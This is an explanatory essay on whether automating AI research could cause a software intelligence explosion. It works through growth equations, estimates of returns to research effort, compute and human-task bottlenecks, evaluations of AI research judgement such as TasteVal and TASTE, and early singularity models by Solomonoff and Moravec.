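Companies could distinguish between these causes by publishing the training compute behind each point on their loss curves. If OpenAI was catching up, its pretraining compute should have risen sharply in early 2026, and the fall in loss should slow once it has used up its backlog of ideas. If AI assistance is responsible, loss should keep falling quickly without a matching increase in compute. Companies could also run Davidson's test, training small versions of their new models with the previous year's compute. A large improvement at constant compute would show that the new algorithms work without more chips, but not whether people or AI systems found them.

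## AI that improves AI software, and diminishing returns

Once AI research is fully automated, better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates diminishing returns with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress slows.

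Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. Two researchers finish the second in a month and a half, and four researchers finish the third in just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Because the number of researchers doubles each time, progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two.

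### The growth equation

Most models of this feedback use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in the whole economy. Chan and colleagues write it as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the level of AI software, E is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the speed of improvement relative to the current level:

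growth rate = E^λ / A^β

The parameter λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more simultaneous research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers often duplicate each other's work, doubling their number raises the growth rate by only 41%. The parameter β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time software doubles, unless research effort increases. A fixed number of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress.

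Full automation links E to A. Suppose A measures how efficiently AI models run. When A doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much computation, so a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many. Research effort is then proportional to A, and the equations become:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. The growth rate increases as software improves if λ is greater than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is known as the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. In the two examples with papers, r is about 0.6 and 1.7.

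The table shows how long software would take to improve by various amounts if the first doubling took one month and λ were 1.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | 32-fold improvement | 1,000-fold | Million-fold | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 10 months | 4.5 years | 91 years | Never |
| 1 | 100% | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 89% | 4.0 months | 6.3 months | 8.3 months | 9.2 months |
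| 3 | 63% | 2.4 months | 2.7 months | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

Growth is exponential when r is exactly 1, slows without ever stopping when r is below 1, and reaches infinity at a finite date when r is above 1. The value of r affects the first few doublings much less than later ones. Even with r at 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the recent yearly growth in the capacity of leading AI systems from software and hardware combined.

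Writers use the letter r for different things. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is easy to confuse with the ratio λ/β because growth accelerates when either exceeds 1, and the two are equal when β is 1. They can also differ widely. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the same condition as φ + λ > 1, where φ is 1 − β, but they apply it only if extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

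### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research, because people have been improving software for decades. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew at a steady rate, the extra effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty. In that case:

r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

For example, if software efficiency doubles every nine months and research effort doubles every 12, r is 1.33.

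The table lists the main estimates. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) covers five kinds of software. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies a similar method to three areas of AI research. The most recent estimate is from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

| Source | What it covers | Central estimate of r | Range |
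|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
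| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.4–2.7 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI research, adjusted for scarce compute | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency, mainly in running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only two of the ranges are entirely above it, including the one for language models, the most relevant field. The chess estimate, which is below 1, has the best data because chess programs have ratings that show how they improved over time. For the three areas of AI research, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume that progress was constant.

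Their estimate for language models also depends heavily on how they measure research effort. The figure of 1.9 comes from counting published papers, but they also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget between 2022 and 2025. Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, r comes to about 0.96. The choice between these two reasonable measures therefore determines whether the estimate implies that progress accelerates or slows down.

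Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for computer algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, though they advise taking this with "an especially large grain of salt".

Research in the wider economy appears to have much lower returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for technological progress as a whole, which makes r about 0.3. The case for a software intelligence explosion therefore depends on AI software being unusually easy to improve.

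### Measuring the efficiency of running models

Most estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run a trained model. Tadepalli therefore gives most weight to the falling cost of running models that achieve a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, this cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

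That figure comes from a small number of models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates of training efficiency, which together suggest that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so r is 1.07. At that value, doubling the total research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing.

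Used separately, the four estimates would give very different values of r. With the same figure for staff growth, the estimate based on the cost of running models gives 1.4, while the lowest training estimate, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing, gives 0.1.

To see how much this uncertainty affected the conclusion, Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. For an explosion to occur in the model, AI systems must also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains, but occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest gains. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

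Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion. The data are noisy and come from different periods. For example, the staff figures begin in late 2022, while the running-cost figures cover April 2024 to November 2025.

### From today's pace to ten times as fast

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on λ minus β. Chan and colleagues use averages across Ho and Whitfill's three areas of research, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software raises the growth rate by about 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

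They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as software improvements have recently taken to double the efficiency of training. The second would then take about 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Progress would be ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, when software was roughly 370 times as efficient as at the start. These doublings would take about 17 months in total.

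The same numbers imply infinite progress after about 19 months:

4.5 / (1 − 0.763) ≈ 19 months

In this model, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before that date. Progress is 10 times as fast as at the start when a tenth of the 19 months remains, and 100 times as fast when a hundredth remains (about six days). About 14 hours before the end, progress is 1,000 times as fast and software doubles about every three hours, whereas leading companies now spend months training a single large model.

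The earlier part of the curve can still be useful even though the curve eventually reaches infinity. Ord compares it to exponential growth, which can describe a population's early growth very well even though no population grows forever. An accelerating curve could likewise fit a large increase in AI capabilities before something outside the model slows it down. A 370-fold improvement is not outlandish, since the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by more than that since 2019. But for the curve to fit, r would have to stay constant throughout, and economists have mostly tested the equation on growth of a few per cent a year.

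The infinite result also depends on the form of the equation. Ord shows that growth can accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any particular date. Suppose each doubling of software adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor. Successive doublings might then take about 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month and so on. The total time grows without limit as these are added up, so software never reaches infinity, although it eventually grows faster than any exponential. Historical data are too rough to distinguish this growth from the standard model's.

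A λ of 1.40 is also probably too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher would become more productive when more of them worked at once. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because some parallel work is wasted. Ho and Whitfill call estimates above 1 unrealistic and say the data are too limited to measure λ and β separately, though they hope the ratio is more reliable.

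If the estimate of the ratio r is right but the estimate of λ is too high, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. The table holds r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 30 months |

However, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, with no immediate speed-up from automation. If millions of AI researchers made progress eight times as fast from the first day, each doubling would take an eighth as long, and the roughly nine doublings that take 17 months in the original example would take about two months.

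### Why the true value could be lower or higher

The estimates of r come from a period of rapidly growing compute, so they may include gains that researchers could not have made with a fixed number of chips. Mainly for this reason, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 for a fixed number of chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a shortage of compute for experiments could cut r to a third of its estimated value, which would put all their estimates below 1.

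The choice of efficiency measure can have a similar effect. In computer vision, Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance between 2012 and 2019, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Using OpenAI's figure with the same growth in research effort would reduce an r of 1.4 to about 0.8.

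Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, such as fine-tuning a model for particular tasks or giving it better tools. These gains multiply those from better training algorithms. Eth and Davidson guess that including them could raise r by up to a factor of two. They think also including new capabilities, as opposed to greater efficiency, could raise it by up to another factor of two.

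Errors in measuring research effort could make the estimate of r too high or too low. Counting only papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the Transformer's "residual connections", which drew heavily on work in computer vision. But counting every computer vision paper would include much research unrelated to language models. The effect on r depends on which kind of research grew faster. Ho and Whitfill think university research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it with the company figures would raise r. If total research effort grew half as fast as they estimate, r would be twice as high.

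The equation may also measure the wrong thing, because in its simplest form better software produces more AI researchers, not cleverer ones. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little. Tadepalli similarly objects that, under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

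Chan and colleagues assume that a given improvement in training efficiency is worth the same proportional increase in the number of researchers. They acknowledge that this assumption is questionable. If a more capable researcher can make discoveries that no number of weaker ones could, the true r would be higher. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence may have improved much more slowly than efficiency, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

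Finally, r will not stay constant. Software can get only so much out of a fixed number of chips, and at that limit r would be zero because more research could not improve the software. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the limit to be just above human ability. They expect the first AI systems that can automate AI research to need far more computation to train than a human brain performs by adulthood, which would leave a lot of room for improvement. They also point out that if AI systems can automate this research sooner, fewer of the easy gains will have been used up, so r is more likely to be above 1 at that point.

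### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden use an estimate of r and two other estimates to calculate a roughly 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress will happen in one year, and a roughly 20% chance that at least ten years will. Their model keeps the number of chips constant.

| Input | Range | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
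| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible further gains in software efficiency | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times | Not stated |

The initial speed-up is largely a matter of judgement. Five AI researchers estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently produced half of AI progress and extra compute the other half. With compute fixed, software would have to improve ten times as fast as before to make overall progress five times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied that software would improve 28 times as fast. The central value of 8 is lower than both figures.

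The distance to the limit is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first fully automated AI researchers take 10²⁸ operations to train. They estimate that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before AI systems learn as efficiently as people do. They then add gains from better data and from learning methods better than the brain's, a step they say involves "a fair amount of guesswork".

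In the model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. If the limit is 10¹¹ times the starting efficiency, or about 37 doublings away, progress accelerates for only about six doublings and peaks at no more than about one and a half times its initial speed. With these values, most of the speed comes from the large workforce available on the first day rather than from the feedback loop.

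This makes the forecast of three years of progress in one less dependent on r than it might appear. Software has to replace the contribution of extra compute as well as make its own, so three years of overall progress require six years of software progress. An initial eightfold speed-up is enough if progress does not slow much during the year. Ten years of progress in one requires software to improve at an average of 20 times its recent pace, which takes an unusually large initial speed-up or a long period of acceleration. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one would probably require a completely new approach to AI.

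Some forecasters expect less progress than Davidson and Houlden do, and others expect faster progress. According to Davidson and Houlden, the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, forecasts a faster explosion. A rough calculation with Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance that progress would be faster than in the median version of that scenario.

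## Bottlenecks from experiments and from tasks left to people

In its simplest form, the growth equation counts researchers but not the resources they use. AI research depends on experiments, because researchers can rarely tell in advance which changes to a model will help, and experiments need chips. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the chips it has, but it doesn't add chips for experiments. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and 100,000 GPUs for experiments, or 100 GPUs each. If 20 million AI researchers replace them, each can use one GPU for about seven minutes a day. The AI researchers also need chips to run on, and using chips from the experiments for this makes the shortage worse.

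Work that AI cannot do creates a similar problem. If people still have to choose the projects, millions of AI systems doing research may have to wait for a few thousand people. In both cases the pace of progress depends on how well a plentiful input can replace a scarce one.

### How well thinking can replace experiments

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, and a company that wants the same output responds by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. Plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other when σ is above 1, but the scarcer input becomes the bottleneck when σ is below 1.

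The usual formula combines experimental compute K and thinking L into a single quantity of research effort. With equal weight on each, it is:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose experimental compute (K) and thinking (L) both start at 1, and L then grows 100-fold while K stays fixed. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and research effort rises to (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and research effort rises only to 1/(½ + ½ × 0.01), or about 2.

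| σ | Effort with 100 times the thinking | With a million times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu show how the condition for an explosion depends on σ when the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, r must be greater than 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r must be greater than 1 divided by the weight on thinking, or greater than 2 if the weights are equal. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

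A σ below 1 still allows a large speed-up. With σ at 0.83, progress could become up to 32 times as fast before the shortage of experiments stopped it from accelerating. It would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and compared each company's research compute per employee with the ratio of its wages to the price of compute.

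Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies' compute per employee grew more than proportionally. The first version of the analysis therefore estimates σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute is associated with about 28% more compute per employee, and a company with abundant AI researchers could make progress without many more chips.

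The second version counts experiments instead of units of compute, and assumes that researchers have to test ideas for a large model on models of nearly the same size. If a company's experimental compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these "near-frontier" experiments than before. Training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies nonetheless spent a growing share of their research money on compute, as they would if people could not replace experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

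The two versions differ on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. A statistical reason to prefer the second is that adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the estimate of σ, when it should have made no difference if the first were correct.

However, the second version depends on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

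The first estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That reverses the conclusion in theory, because any value below 1 puts a ceiling on progress. But if thinking and compute had equal weights, the ceiling would be about 300 times the original research effort, which would do little to restrain the early part of a takeoff.

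### Davidson's case against a compute bottleneck

Davidson calls the shortage of compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, and answers it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Sceptics often take a value of σ, the elasticity of substitution, from other industries. For example, researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for workers and machinery in American manufacturing, and argued that a similar value would end an explosion before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson reports that economists' estimates correspond to ceilings of 2 to 100 times the original pace.

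Davidson finds most of those ceilings implausibly low. With σ at 0.7, trillions of superintelligent researchers would make AI progress only five or six times as fast as today. Davidson considers any ceiling below 10 times implausible and doubts those below 30. Abundant researchers could test ideas on smaller models, design each experiment more carefully, stop failing experiments early and make the code more efficient at every level. A washing-machine factory has far less room for such improvements. However, Davidson bases these figures on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through the possibilities, and accepts that a sceptic could insist the true ceiling is low.

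The estimates from manufacturing may also be unreliable here, because they come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas automation could multiply the amount of thinking by many thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee at an AI company were as good as the best one.

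Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because firms learn to organise their work around whatever they have most of. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. Whether they could do it that quickly would depend on how many experiments they needed to find an arrangement that worked.

Davidson's strongest theoretical argument is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Each doubling of software efficiency would then double both inputs, so research effort would double whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion would again be r > 1.

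A sceptic can reply that efficiency gains do not reduce the compute needed for near-frontier experiments, because developers use the same gains to train more capable frontier models. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of the company's compute. He also argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. Algorithmic progress has not slowed, as it should have if these experiments were the bottleneck.

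The second answer has two weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of measured algorithmic progress may come from using older inventions, such as the Transformer, at larger scale, so measured progress could have stayed steady even if researchers were making fewer new discoveries. The companies also hired many more researchers over the same period, which could have hidden part of a slowdown unless σ is close to zero.

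Davidson's best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. With 100 times as much thinking, research effort is 6 times as high at the lower value and 10 times as high at the upper one, but with 100,000 times as much thinking, it is 20 and 316 times as high. Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to prevent a software intelligence explosion from starting but could well stop it later. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40% and calls its numbers very tentative.

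Under the demanding definition behind that estimate, an explosion requires effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without any new hardware. At the 2.5-fold yearly gain measured for GPT-2's loss, better algorithms would take more than 12 years to achieve that. A smaller speed-up is more likely and could still matter a great deal.

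### Getting more from each experiment

Some of Davidson's claims can now be tested. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI systems use experimental compute when they decide which experiments to run. It used eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The AI system being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI coder, the same one for every participant, ran the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each task served as the comparison.

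Claude Opus 5.5 did best. On average, the best expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as the model to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, including the GPU, and an attempt by an expert cost $9,123.

This kind of advantage is most valuable when experiments are the bottleneck. In the example with σ at 0.5, 100 times as much thinking only doubled research effort. If the researchers also got 2.3 times as much out of each unit of experimental compute, research effort would grow by almost another factor of 2.3, to 4.5 times its original level.

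Thinking more between experiments may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53% more total cost, but the confidence interval for the efficiency gain, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no improvement. The model also searched the literature more widely, predicted results in advance and set out conditions for abandoning an experiment.

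The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At the recent rate it would grow 16-fold in a year, which would greatly ease a compute bottleneck. But the quality of the final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The models have mostly become quicker at finding good solutions of a familiar kind. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the solutions, and it found none with a major component absent from the existing literature. The human experts' solutions had no such components either.

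The tasks also suit AI systems. Each runs on a single GPU, and scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but the experts in that comparison could still see their scores. Researchers at leading companies often work without a clear score and on much larger models. So although TasteVal supports Davidson's claim that good judgement can save compute, it cannot show whether small experiments are enough to improve frontier models.

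### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Even unlimited chips would not remove the other bottleneck, the tasks left to people. Tadepalli models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. The model divides progress into capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Improvement at a task AI could already do counts as efficiency.

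An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold everything else back. The most research that a fixed human staff could then produce, even with unlimited AI labour, is:

maximum research = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ now measures how easily output on one task can replace output on another. Nobody has estimated this σ for AI research. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy. The table gives the maximum as a multiple of what the human researchers could do without AI.

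| Share of tasks automated | If tasks cannot replace each other (σ = 0) | If σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

The middle column matches Amdahl's law. The figures in the last column are much higher because extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for too little work on the others.

If AI systems become more capable but need as much computation to run as before, a shortage of AI labour limits progress. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 9,000 more. If its AI systems learn new kinds of task, they only spread the same labour across more tasks, so the total cannot exceed 10,000 researchers' worth of work until the software needs less computation.

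Tadepalli calculates one rate of return for efficiency and another for capability. The rate for efficiency is r. The rate for capability is the number of times the maximum in the formula doubles when the total research done so far doubles once. Both rates must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
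| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Only capability improved fast enough in 37% of the simulations, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in another 7%. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. This is surprising because people who doubt that AI will soon automate research usually point to what it cannot do.

Tadepalli could not observe the share of research tasks that AI can do, and instead estimated capability from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. How much work a longer horizon automates depends on how research time divides between short and long tasks. METR's data on how long people took to complete its test tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

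That last figure comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while research projects often last months. The central estimate also depends heavily on σ. If tasks could not replace each other at all, the return on capability would fall from 3.45 to about 1.35. If each doubling of the horizon also automated only the smallest share of the remaining work that Tadepalli considers plausible, the return would be about 0.54, too low for an explosion.

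The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. Its chips only run AI researchers, who never have to wait for an experiment or a training run to finish. The 49% figure therefore does not reflect the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. If experiments are as hard to replace as their second estimate implies, many of the simulated explosions would stall.

Other omissions make an explosion look less likely than it may be. The model always leaves some share of the tasks to people, so it cannot describe what happens after full automation. It also treats AI systems with far better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the probability of an explosion from better judgement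 alone rose from 51% to 88%. They describe this as a naive extrapolation.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Tadepalli also assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Choosing between research projects may be an exception, because an experienced researcher can form an opinion of a proposal in minutes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict these opinions for AI safety research.

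Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had confidently scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores were higher for the same proposal 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, and the worst did so 41% of the time. Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released after Fable 5, scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

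Part of the failure may come from how the test presents the proposals. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the instructions told them not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

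TASTE is a narrow test that covers one field and uses proposals from a single AI model. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and they agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions and filtering. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. A commenter on *TASTE* objects that neither the people nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. Above all, the test measures agreement with researchers, and nobody knows whether the proposals they preferred would have led to better results.

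Models do much better when they can try out their ideas and measure the results. In August 2026, the month TASTE appeared, Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed methods for reducing measurable failures in AI models, such as deception, and that the best methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. TasteVal likewise gave models a problem and a score to improve, so it did not test whether they could choose a problem worth solving.

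If people had to keep making those choices, the effect on a takeoff would depend on σ. Suppose choosing projects accounts for 5% of research and AI does the rest. By Tadepalli's formula, unlimited AI labour could increase research output about 2,000-fold if σ is 0.61, but only 20-fold if the other tasks cannot make up for slow decisions.

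## How the length of each improvement cycle limits acceleration

The speed explosion, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, is the simplest form of the argument from faster computation, because no experiments or human decisions slow the AI designers. But to sustain this pace, every part of making a new computer would have to speed up along with the designers' thinking. They would eventually have to produce a new generation of machines in an hour, and soon afterwards in a microsecond.

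### Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations

This steady halving simplifies the model in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In that model, human computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years. A fixed yearly budget then buys machines that work as extra computer scientists, and costs fall faster in proportion to the size of the combined community:

dc/dt = Rx

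d(ln x)/dt = kc

Here c is the size of the community relative to the original human one, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, R is the budget, and k is a constant chosen so that costs halve every four years when c is 1. Cheaper computers enlarge the community, which then lowers the cost of computers further.

The value of c reaches infinity in a finite time, however small the budget. This takes about four and a half years if a year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price. It takes 11 years with a tenth of that budget, and between 21 and 22 years with a hundredth.

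Solomonoff warned that infinities usually mean the equations are no longer valid, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least 100-fold in the 11-year case. In the equations, the community reaches that size only about six weeks before the date of the infinity, when the cost of computing is halving every two weeks. Past cost reductions had depended on new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit, so the equations would probably have failed well before then.

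In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest feedback between knowledge and computing power that would still make knowledge infinite on a finite date. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, but judged this too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He then found a much weaker assumption that gives the same result when computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. That power need only grow with the square of knowledge, perhaps because the speed and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge. If power itself grows only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential and knowledge never becomes infinite.

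The same threshold applies to successive generations of computers. Suppose the first takes two years to design, and the nth generation is n times as fast as the first. Successive designs then take two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on. The thousandth is ready after 15 years and the millionth after 29, and the total time grows without limit. If the nth generation is instead n² times as fast, infinitely many generations take a total of 3.3 years.

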